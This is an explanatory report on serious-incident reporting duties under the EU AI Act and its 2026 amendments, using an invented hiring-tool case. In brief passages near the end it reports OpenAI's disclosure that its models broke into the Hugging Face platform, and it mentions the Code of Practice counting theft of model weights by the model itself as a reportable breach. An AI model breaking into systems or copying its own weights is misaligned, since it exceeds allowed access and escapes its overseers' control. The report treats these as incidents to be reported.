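# Serious-incident reporting under the EU AI Act for high-risk systems and systemic-risk models

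## The two reporting duties and the terms they use

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and a second regulation, the AI Omnibus, amended it in July 2026. The Act requires two groups of companies to tell public authorities when their technology leads to serious harm. Companies that make AI systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, report under Article 73, normally to an authority in the country where the incident occurred. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models report to the European Commission under Article 55. Both duties apply to "serious incidents", a term that covers certain harms to people, infrastructure, property and the environment, as well as infringements of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights.

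### Systems, models and the companies behind them

The Act distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models. A model is a component and is not a system on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a GPT model, which writes the answers, with an interface, filters and standing instructions built by OpenAI. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other firms, which build quite different products on them.

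Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the current definitions. An AI system is machine-based, works with some autonomy, and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems.

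A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. An employer that builds a screening tool and uses it on its own applicants is both a provider and a deployer.

In an invented example, ModelCo trains a large language model and sells access to it. ToolCo, a Dutch firm with no ownership ties to ModelCo, builds a hiring tool on that model. The tool reads CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and gives the employer a ranked list. A Belgian supermarket chain buys the tool and interviews only the top twenty applicants. ModelCo is the provider of the model, ToolCo is the provider of the system, and the chain is the deployer. The Act also calls ToolCo a "downstream provider", meaning a company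 that integrates a model into a system.

Now suppose the tool marks down applicants with North African surnames. The cause may lie in ModelCo's training data, in the instructions ToolCo wrote around the model, or in an interaction between the two. On the first day, nobody knows which. ToolCo has the CVs and the scores but cannot look inside the model, and ModelCo has at most the requests from one customer among thousands.

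### When a system is high-risk

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, imposes heavy obligations on a "high-risk" group, requires transparency in some others and leaves the rest alone. The Article 73 duty applies to the high-risk group, which a system can enter in two ways.

The first is based on Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system qualifies if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) gives toys, lifts and medical devices as examples. It describes the draft classification guidelines that the Commission released in May 2026, after missing a February deadline.

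The AI Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exclude systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance. So software that positions idle lifts to shorten queues performs no safety function. The definition still covers a component whose failure would endanger someone. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft, and Article 73 is not one of them.

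A system can also be classed as high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives as examples CV-sorting software, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, exam scoring and remote biometric identification. These uses mostly endanger a person's rights and prospects, and classification under Annex III does not require an outside assessment of a physical product.

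A provider can avoid high-risk classification under Annex III if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or prepares material for a human assessment. ToolCo cannot use this exception, because it never covers systems that profile people by automatically processing personal data to evaluate them, and scoring applicants on their CVs clearly does this. Stating in the small print that the tool is for general office use would not help ToolCo either. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification depends on the intended purpose as the provider specifies it, but the Act counts sales materials and promotional statements as part of that specification.

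### When a model carries systemic risk

The test for models is different and depends on how capable the model is, regardless of how it is used. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

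Because "most advanced" is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, has the same threshold as the original Act. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

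The computation threshold can stop matching the definition. As developers spend more on training, a fixed threshold catches models that are no longer among the most advanced, while better algorithms may let a developer build one of the most advanced models with less computation. The Commission could address the second problem by designating such models itself, but it does not seem to be in a hurry to do so. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported from an internal document that the Commission had de-prioritised work on the designation criteria for the year. For now, the threshold probably determines how most models are classified.

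The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the number of developers of systemic-risk models at "a handful". The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as companies the model rules would affect, but did not separate systemic-risk models from ordinary general-purpose ones.

The two classifications are independent. If ModelCo's model is above the threshold, the hiring tool is a high-risk system built on a systemic-risk model, and both reporting duties apply. If ToolCo switches to a small model from another supplier, ToolCo keeps its own duty, but its model supplier is no longer a systemic-risk provider. If a different customer uses ModelCo's model for a recipe chatbot, nobody has an Article 73 duty for the chatbot, but ModelCo still has its Article 55 duty.

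### The authorities

Market surveillance authorities are national bodies that enforce EU product law. They inspect goods already on sale and can order a company to fix or withdraw them, and the AI Act gives them the same job for AI systems. How well they can do it varies. According to the recitals of the AI Omnibus, Member States were late in setting up their national arrangements. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission said that effective enforcement still depended on governments designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

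The AI Office is part of the Commission, and every reference to it in the Act legally means the Commission. The Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. It also supervises some systems, chiefly those whose provider also made the underlying model, so it matters that ToolCo and ModelCo are separate firms.

Article 77 bodies are the national authorities that enforce fundamental-rights law, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, an Austrian government page, explains that a body qualifies because national legislation, not the AI Act, already gives it supervisory or enforcement powers over fundamental rights. The Act's original wording, which Springlex's *Article 77* reproduces, also lets these bodies demand the documentation that companies keep under the Act on Annex III systems when they need it to do their work.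 A body with the right to a technical file may still be unable to use it. IHREC's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, from the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, pressed for revisions so that equality bodies could "promptly and effectively obtain, understand and use" such documents.

### What each duty requires

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the Member State where it occurred. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and ordinarily within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also requires the authority to inform the Article 77 bodies if the incident is an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and to notify the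 Commission of every serious incident, whether or not the authority has acted on it.

Under *Article 55*, the provider of a systemic-risk model must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider reports to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities. The article sets no limit in days and does not state what triggers the duty. Under the European Commission's *Recital 115*, the provider should report when the development or use of its model causes a serious incident despite the provider's efforts to prevent one.

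In the invented case, ToolCo reports to the market surveillance authority in Belgium, where the supermarket chain turned the applicants away. If ModelCo learns that its model was a cause, it reports to the AI Office in Brussels. On paper, both reports reach the Commission, ToolCo's indirectly. The Belgian authority must also tell the Article 77 bodies, which know discrimination law, about ToolCo's report. Article 55 has no such requirement for ModelCo's report. It mentions "national competent authorities", but the Act defines these as market surveillance authorities and the bodies that oversee product assessors, which do not automatically include equality bodies.

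The Commission also uses separate documents for the two duties. Its guidance on Article 73 expressly does not cover Article 55, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate reporting template for systemic-risk models.

### Why the Act has two duties

The Commission proposed the Act as a product law in 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under EU product-safety law, a manufacturer usually checks its product against legal requirements, affixes the CE mark and sells across the Union, and national authorities monitor what happens afterwards. Article 73 follows this pattern. An authority that receives a report has seven days to take appropriate measures, and both those measures and its notice to the Commission follow the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which also covers ordinary goods. The Commission's guidance on what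 counts as serious harm to health also draws on a document about medical devices.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, lists the chapter on general-purpose models among the changes that the Council and the Parliament made to the original proposal. These models fit product-safety law badly because that law starts from what a product is for, and ModelCo's model can be used for hiring, recipes, computer code and other tasks its customers choose. The legislators therefore regulated systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. Central supervision suited the new chapter because there were few companies to supervise and each sold the same model in every Member State, so there was little reason for 27 authorities to examine it separately.

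The law therefore has two supervisory structures. The 2026 amendments moved some of the boundary between them and postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later.

### What reporting is meant to achieve

When the European Commission opened a consultation on Article 73 in September 2025, it said the duty's purposes were to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust (*AI Act*, 2025). According to the Commission's more detailed *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), reports should work as an early warning system that lets authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". They should also make providers, and to some extent users, answer for how their systems perform, and allow authorities to order corrections in time.

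The Belgian authority needs only one report to make ToolCo repair its tool, but early warning depends on someone reading several reports together to find a pattern. If a Spanish firm built its own hiring tool on ModelCo's model and reported the same fault in Madrid, each national authority would see one defective product. Only someone who had both reports and knew that both tools ran on the same model would have reason to suspect the model. Article 73 itself does not require a provider to name the model underlying its system.

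Early warning also depends on somebody noticing the harm, and a violation of fundamental rights is harder to notice than a falling lift. As the European Commission's overview page explains, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it can be difficult to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring. A rejected applicant in Belgium sees only their own rejection. The bias shows up, and can be reported, only when ToolCo or the supermarket chain compares scores across many applicants.

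## Which reporting route applies, and from what date

Until July 2026 the Act had one reporting route for high-risk systems and another for systemic-risk models. The AI Omnibus added a third, which requires some providers of high-risk systems to report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, usually because they also made the model inside the system. The routes start on different dates, and only the one for systemic-risk models is in operation today. ToolCo most likely has no duty to report before December 2027.

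### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

Under the original Article 75, the AI Office could supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was built on. The Office's powers were not exclusive, and incident reports still went to national authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, rewrote the article, and the AI Office is now "exclusively competent" for systems built on their provider's own model and for systems inside the largest online platforms.

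The own-model rule covers any system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, or if the two developers belong to the same undertaking. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit, which can include a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) paraphrases the rule as covering the "same group of undertakings". A model developer therefore cannot change its supervisor by having a subsidiary sell the product.

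National authorities keep four kinds of system even when the provider made the model:

- systems related to products under the Annex I laws, such as medical devices and lifts;
- systems for critical infrastructure, listed in point 2 of Annex III;
- systems that law-enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
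- systems for the administration of justice, from point 8 of Annex III.

According to the recitals, these exceptions exist mainly because some fields already have specialist supervisors. The justice exception does not cover systems meant to influence elections, which point 8 also lists, so those remain under the AI Office.

The exception for police, border and financial bodies has a drafting problem. Its condition refers to Article 74(6), which concerns only financial institutions, whose financial supervisor also oversees AI directly connected with their financial services. Read literally, the exception would therefore cover no police systems. The drafters probably meant the condition to limit only the part about financial institutions, so that a bank's credit-scoring system stays with the financial supervisor but its hiring tool does not. The problem should rarely matter, because few police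 forces or banks train general-purpose models.

The platform rule covers AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can have this status. The rule applies regardless of who made the model, and the four exceptions do not apply. The Commission already supervises these companies under the Digital Services Act, and according to the recitals, the change is meant to keep the two kinds of supervision coherent.

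Both rules apply to providers, and to a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. An ordinary customer, such as the Belgian supermarket chain, remains under national supervision regardless of who sold it the tool. Systems used by the EU's own institutions are excluded, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees them.

Article 75(1a) requires providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision to report serious incidents to the AI Office, "by way of derogation from Article 73". Paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73 still apply with the necessary adjustments, so these providers have the same deadlines and duty to investigate as providers that report to national authorities. The AI Office passes the relevant information on to one national authority.

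The AI Office does not receive incident reports about every system it supervises. It supervises ChatGPT, for example, because OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models inside it. But reporting under Article 75(1a) applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is not usually one. If such a chatbot contributes to a death, any duty to report comes from Article 55 and concerns the underlying model.

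### Four cases

The national route applies to ToolCo's hiring tool. ToolCo and ModelCo are separate undertakings, so the own-model rule does not apply, and the supermarket chain is not an online platform. Once Article 73 applies, ToolCo reports in Belgium, despite its Dutch address.

If a very large job-search platform builds ToolCo's tool into its site, the tool becomes a system integrated into a platform, and ToolCo reports to the AI Office instead, even though it is still independent. Article 75 does not settle where ToolCo should report if it sells the same tool to both the platform and the supermarket chain. Central supervision exists because of the platform's reach, so the supermarket's copy probably remains under the Belgian authority, but a cautious provider would ask both regulators.

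If ModelCo sells the same tool under its own name, it reports to the AI Office, because it has developed both the model and the system and hiring is not among the exceptions. The same applies if ModelCo buys ToolCo and runs it as a subsidiary. In both cases, the Belgian authority remains responsible only for the supermarket chain, even though the tool, the customer and the rejected applicants are the same. If the model carries systemic risk, ModelCo may also have to report under Article 55. The AI Office receives both reports, but Article 75(1a) does not merge them.

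Under the new route, companies that sell products built on their own models therefore send both their system and model reports to one authority, which can compare them. For independent firms' products, the two kinds of report still go to different authorities, as they did before July 2026.

A medical device takes the national route even if its manufacturer trained the model. For example, a surgical robot that uses AI to guide its instruments is an Annex I product, so the own-model rule does not cover it. Under Article 73(10), which Osborne Clarke reproduces in full, the AI Act's reporting duty for AI in medical devices covers only infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The manufacturer reports these to an authority that the Member State has chosen for the purpose. If the robot injures a patient, the manufacturer reports under the EU's medical-device rules. If diagnostic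 software repeatedly misses a disease in one ethnic group, and this infringes an EU obligation on equal treatment, the manufacturer reports under Article 73.

If ModelCo's model carries systemic risk, ModelCo uses the Article 55 route for the model itself, regardless of who built the product in which the harm appeared. Providers already use this route. According to Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

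### The dates the AI Omnibus changed

Under the original Act, the main high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but by late 2025 the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes pressure from industry and Member States, and the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

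| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 duties for systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Article 55 duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
| Enforcement against model providers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Classification and main duties for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Classification and main duties for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

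The original Article 113 set a start date of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems, so the AI Omnibus delayed Annex III systems by 16 months and Annex I systems by 12. Summaries of the change sometimes give both the same original date. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, for example, lists 2 August 2026 for both.

The AI Omnibus did not change the dates for systemic-risk models. The duty to report serious incidents has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for failing to report until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Two equally capable models can therefore be under different rules today because one was released a few months earlier.

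### Whether Article 73 already binds anyone

The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and most duties of providers and deployers. It does not cover Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. Article 73 has no special date, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the default date in Article 113. Read alone, Article 73 seems to require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents now.

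Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, records Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to systems under Section A of Annex I. It treats the AI Omnibus as having brought the duty forward for them. This reading has a basis in the text. The original Article 113 delayed "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, which presumably included Article 73 for Annex I products. The AI Omnibus replaced these words with a list of sections that omits Article 73. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also warns that the deferral is limited to Chapter III, though its example of a duty that was not deferred is transparency, not incident reporting.

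Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, and the Act's list of definitions has no entry for the term. Article 6 is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply to hiring tools until December 2027 or to lifts until August 2028. For now, the Act places a duty on providers of high-risk systems, but the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply.

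A defender of the early date could reply that Article 6 is still part of the Act, even though its application has been postponed. Annex III already lists hiring software, and the list could easily be used before it formally applies. This reply has some force if Article 73 is considered alone.

Article 111(2) sets a grace period for high-risk systems that reached the market before "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". The Regulation, including Article 73, applies to operators of these systems only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. For hiring tools, the date is December 2027, so every tool on sale in December 2026 reached the market before it. Even if Article 73 has technically applied since August, the grace period exempts every system it might have covered.

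The phrase "date of application of Chapter III" is imprecise because parts of that chapter, such as the rules on the bodies that assess products, have applied since August 2025. Someone could therefore argue that the cut-off is one of the earlier dates. But the legislators replaced a fixed cut-off of 2 August 2026 with this phrase, which would make little sense if they had wanted to keep that date or set an earlier one. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also reads the cut-off for existing systems as moving with each new high-risk date.

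Two other provisions of the AI Omnibus are consistent with the later dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires. That deadline makes more sense if the plans become compulsory three months later than if they have been compulsory since August 2026. Under the machinery provisions, Article 73 is among the rules that machinery law must reflect by 2 August 2028, a date that, according to the recitals, is meant to align with the start of the high-risk rules.

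The European Commission's updated *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* supports the same conclusion, listing high-risk systems only under December 2027 and August 2028. It lists the rules that authorities have enforced since 2 August 2026 as those on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy. The Commission's earlier *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of Article 73, but it predates the AI Omnibus by ten months. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, also describes the legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed to 2027 and 2028.

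Article 73 probably does not bind providers of Annex III systems before 2 December 2027 or providers of Annex I systems before 2 August 2028. A little doubt remains because the timeline does not mention Article 73 by name. The same limits apply to the AI Office system route, because it too depends on a system being high-risk.

This means that nearly all the uses where discrimination is most likely, such as hiring, credit and exams, are not yet covered by system-level reporting of fundamental-rights incidents. If ToolCo finds today that its tool marks down applicants with North African surnames, the AI Act does not require ToolCo to report it. Only ModelCo could have a duty to report it, and only if its model carries systemic risk and was a cause of the discrimination.

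### Systems already on the market

Many systems will remain outside Article 73 even after December 2027. For systems that private companies use, the grace period has no end date and lasts until the design changes significantly.

The recitals of the AI Omnibus make the exemption broader than it first appears, because it depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" reached the EU market. If ToolCo sells its first copy in November 2026, a Spanish retailer that buys the same version in 2029 also gets an exempt system. ToolCo would have no duty to report an incident at the retailer, while a competitor that launched an almost identical tool in January 2028 would.

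How long ToolCo could keep this advantage depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act does not define that term, though it does define "substantial modification". Under the recitals, sales can continue "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", but only a "significant" change ends the exemption, so the effect of a small change is unclear. Replacing ModelCo's model with a newer one would probably be significant, since the model does the scoring. Rewording one instruction to the model is a harder case, though it could alter the rankings just as much.

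Developers of language models retire old versions fairly often, so tools like ToolCo's may lose the exemption sooner than a lift controller would. The rule also gives ToolCo a reason not to fix any bias it discovers, because rebuilding the scoring to remove it may be the significant change that brings the system under the Act. If ToolCo left the scoring unchanged, it would stay exempt from Article 73, though not from discrimination law.

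Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The European Commission (2025) gave this deadline as 31 December 2030 in its published answers on the Act, but that date belongs to a separate rule for the EU's own large-scale IT systems. The same answers put the cut-off for existing high-risk systems at 2 August 2026, a date the AI Omnibus has since replaced.

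Models have no comparable permanent exemption. From August 2027, the provider of an old systemic-risk model must report incidents even if it has never altered the model. An exempt hiring tool may therefore run on a model that is subject to reporting. An incident with that tool would reach the authorities, if at all, through the model's provider, which knows less about the applicants than the tool's provider does.

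### Machinery

The AI Omnibus also took machinery out of Article 73 by moving the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, alongside the laws on cars and aircraft. A factory robot whose AI stops the arm when a worker comes close will therefore follow machinery law. Lifts and toys remain in Section A, so their makers keep their Article 73 duty. The Commission gained the power to relax some obligations for Section A products where their own laws give equal protection, but not those in Article 73.

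Incident reporting for machinery is meant to return under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the legislators have empowered it to adopt. The acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and several other articles, including Article 73, and must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Omnibus does not specify who will receive the reports or how soon manufacturers must file them.

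It is also unclear whether the new rules will keep the duty to report infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission must ensure protection "consistent with" the AI Act, which is an argument for keeping it. But the new rules will take the form of health and safety requirements, and an infringement of fundamental rights need not injure anyone. For example, a duty written around accidents might not cover a system that assigns heavier work to older employees. The wording "relevant requirements" allows the Commission to carry over all four harms in the AI Act's definition or only the physical ones.

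## Deciding whether an event counts as a serious incident

All three reporting routes depend on one definition. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- (a) a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
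- (c) an infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define most of these words. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described "broad industry criticism" of the confusion they cause for companies setting up reporting procedures. The fullest explanation so far is the draft guidance on Article 73 that the European Commission published for consultation in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. The draft still has placeholders for some examples, so its thresholds may well change.

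### What counts as an incident or malfunction

According to the draft, a system malfunctions if it does not work as intended or falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. An incident is an unplanned deviation in the system's performance. The Commission notes that the wording implies a difference between the two, but advises against treating it as strict. Its examples of malfunctions and incidents are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

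Any system that classifies people or images will misclassify some of them, so this part of the definition excludes very little. The Act does not require incidents to be reported unless they are serious, and in practice that depends almost entirely on the list of harms.

It is harder to decide whether an incident has occurred when a system works as planned. Suppose ToolCo deliberately makes its hiring tool favour applicants who live near the store, and the rule shuts out almost everyone from one immigrant neighbourhood. ToolCo could argue that there was no incident because the tool worked as planned. On that reading, a provider would have to report discrimination that it caused by accident but not discrimination that it built in. The OECD, whose definitions the Commission tries to follow, avoids this problem by counting harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. The Commission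 probably does not intend to exempt planned discrimination, since one of its examples of a reportable event is a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, whether or not anyone planned it.

### Direct and indirect causes

The draft applies a but-for test. An incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have, without it. The cause can be indirect. The Commission's first example is an incorrect analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

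Suppose software marks a chest scan as clear although the scan shows a tumour. The radiologist trusts the result and sends the patient home. Eight months later the tumour has grown, and the patient needs major surgery. Even though a doctor made the decision, the test is what would have happened if the software had worked. If a correct warning would have led to an early biopsy and a small operation, the malfunction caused the harm. This is true even if the patient would have needed some operation anyway, because the harm being assessed is the major surgery.

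The answer changes if a correct result from the software would have made no difference. That would be the case if the radiologist missed the tumour without ever looking at the software's result, or if the tumour had already grown so far by the first scan that the patient needed the major surgery anyway.

The radiologist's mistake does not by itself break the causal link. The draft excludes harm from users' unexpected errors or unexpected use, but it includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider can easily foresee that a busy doctor will rely on a clear result. If a clinic used the software on newborns despite a warning that it worked only for adults, the provider could argue more strongly that the clinic caused the harm, though some misuse is foreseeable even when the manual forbids it.

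Providers will rarely know for certain what would have happened otherwise. Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, but the draft treats "reasonably likely" and "more probable" as the same standard, even though a 30% chance might be reasonably likely without being more probable than the alternative. In its *Consultation Response* (2025), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for banks, called the draft's combination of "likely to be causal" and "indirect causality" confusing without quantitative criteria. The Commission should clarify which standard it means. A percentage would help less than AFME hopes, since nobody at the hospital or the software company could calculate whether the chance was 30% or 60%.

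The Commission's medical example illustrates causation, but cases like it will rarely lead to a report under Article 73, because diagnostic software is usually a medical device and injuries fall under the medical-device rules. Article 55 has no such exception. If the software runs on ModelCo's systemic-risk model, ModelCo may have to report the patient's injury to the AI Office even though the manufacturer reports it under the medical-device rules.

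In the draft's example of a person wrongly refused a loan, the scoring error indirectly causes the refusal, but the refusal is not one of the listed harms unless it also infringes fundamental rights.

### How serious the harm must be

Any death counts if the causal link exists. The draft sets a fairly low bar for injuries and illness. Serious harm to health includes a life-threatening condition, a new or prolonged hospital stay, and even temporary impairment of the body or its functions. It also includes medical treatment needed to prevent such harm. A broken arm would qualify. A psychological illness is serious if it keeps someone from significant life activities, including ordinary daily functioning. The psychological criterion matters most for chatbots, whose users are more likely to suffer psychological harm than physical injury.

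The threshold is much higher for critical infrastructure, where the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an EU directive on essential services, and it covers the facilities, equipment and networks those services need. In the draft, a disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. It is irreversible if it requires physical rebuilding, contaminates water, soil or air, destroys records that nobody can reconstruct, or disables a substation or rail junction that would take years to replace.

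If an AI system that balances an electricity grid caused a ten-hour national blackout but damaged no equipment, the event would probably not qualify under point (b), because restoring the power reversed the disruption. It would qualify under point (a) if a patient at home died because the blackout stopped a ventilator. When a provider does not yet know whether a disruption is irreversible, the Commission still wants an initial report.

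Point (b) may rarely apply to high-risk systems for energy, water, transport and digital networks, although it seems to cover them. According to the draft, existing EU laws on essential services and cybersecurity already require equivalent reports about these networks. Providers of these systems would then report only fundamental-rights infringements under Article 73. Point (b) still applies in full to systemic-risk models.

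The draft's only numerical threshold is for property damage. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The amount of damage should "in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price", but it is not decisive. The Commission also wants providers to consider cultural value, effects on people's livelihoods, permanence and knock-on damage.

A percentage threshold can exclude large losses and include trivial ones. A fire that does €10 million of damage to a factory bought for €300 million falls below the 5% threshold, at 3.3%, while the destruction of a €40 kettle far exceeds it. A footnote in the draft adds that seriousness should generally reflect the scale and monetary value of the harm, which partly addresses the kettle case but still leaves out the factory fire. The test is also harder to apply to data or money, which have no purchase price. AFME nevertheless cited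 the 5% figure as the kind of objective criterion it wanted for fundamental rights as well.

The draft covers environmental harm in less detail. It refers to the EU directives on environmental liability and environmental crime. The factors it lists are the original condition of the area and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage. Contaminated water or a disrupted ecosystem could qualify. Environmental damage does not have to be irreversible, unlike disruption of infrastructure.

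The software industry group BSA (2025) asked the Commission to be more proportionate about what qualifies as a serious incident. The request has some basis for health, because the draft's list comes from medical-device practice, where manufacturers and hospitals have long experience of reporting temporary impairments. The case is much weaker for infrastructure, because the Act's wording already excludes most failures that people would notice.

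### Applying the definition to models

Article 55 applies to models, but Article 3(49) covers only incidents and malfunctions "of an AI system". The Commission acknowledges this mismatch in its draft and refers model providers to other documents.

On a strict reading, ModelCo would have to report only when a system that contains its model has an incident. This would still cover many cases, since a model normally reaches people through a system. For example, if ToolCo's hiring tool discriminates because of a flaw in ModelCo's model, the tool has had an incident and the model was a cause of it.

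The strict reading works badly when nothing is wrong with the system. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software that destroys a hospital's patient records. The chatbot may have worked just as it does for any programmer. The strict reading also works badly when hardly any system is involved, for instance if someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a server.

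A looser reading replaces "system" with "model" throughout the definition. Recital 115 supports this reading by referring to serious incidents caused by the development or use of a model, although a recital can only help interpret a definition, not change it. The looser reading is probably right, since the strict one leaves out several of the dangers that led legislators to single out these models.

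The *Code of Practice* (2025) takes the looser approach. Model providers can sign and follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, and its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic-risk models. Signatories report when the "involvement of their model" directly or indirectly led to a listed harm, or when they suspect with reasonable likelihood that it did, even if the model did not malfunction. In the hospital example, the model's provider would report because the model helped to write the malicious software.

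The Code repeats the harms in Article 3(49) and specifies that harm to health can be mental or physical. Signatories also report a "serious cybersecurity breach", a category that is not in the Act. It includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights by an outsider or by the model itself.

The Code's addition of breaches such as the theft of model weights conflicts with its own glossary, under which the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. Article 3(49) of the Act defines "serious incident". If thieves copy ModelCo's weights but have not yet harmed anyone with them, there may be no serious incident under that definition, even though the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting the theft. A signatory could use the glossary to argue that it has nothing to report. The better view is that it has promised to report such breaches, because otherwise the extra category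 would have no purpose, although breaking that promise would not automatically break the law.

Companies that have not signed the Code have only the Act's definition of a serious incident to apply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national and EU rules, describes the Code as putting Article 55 into practice "for signatories".

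Because of this uncertainty, commentators already disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Bastians and Herbosch consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report.

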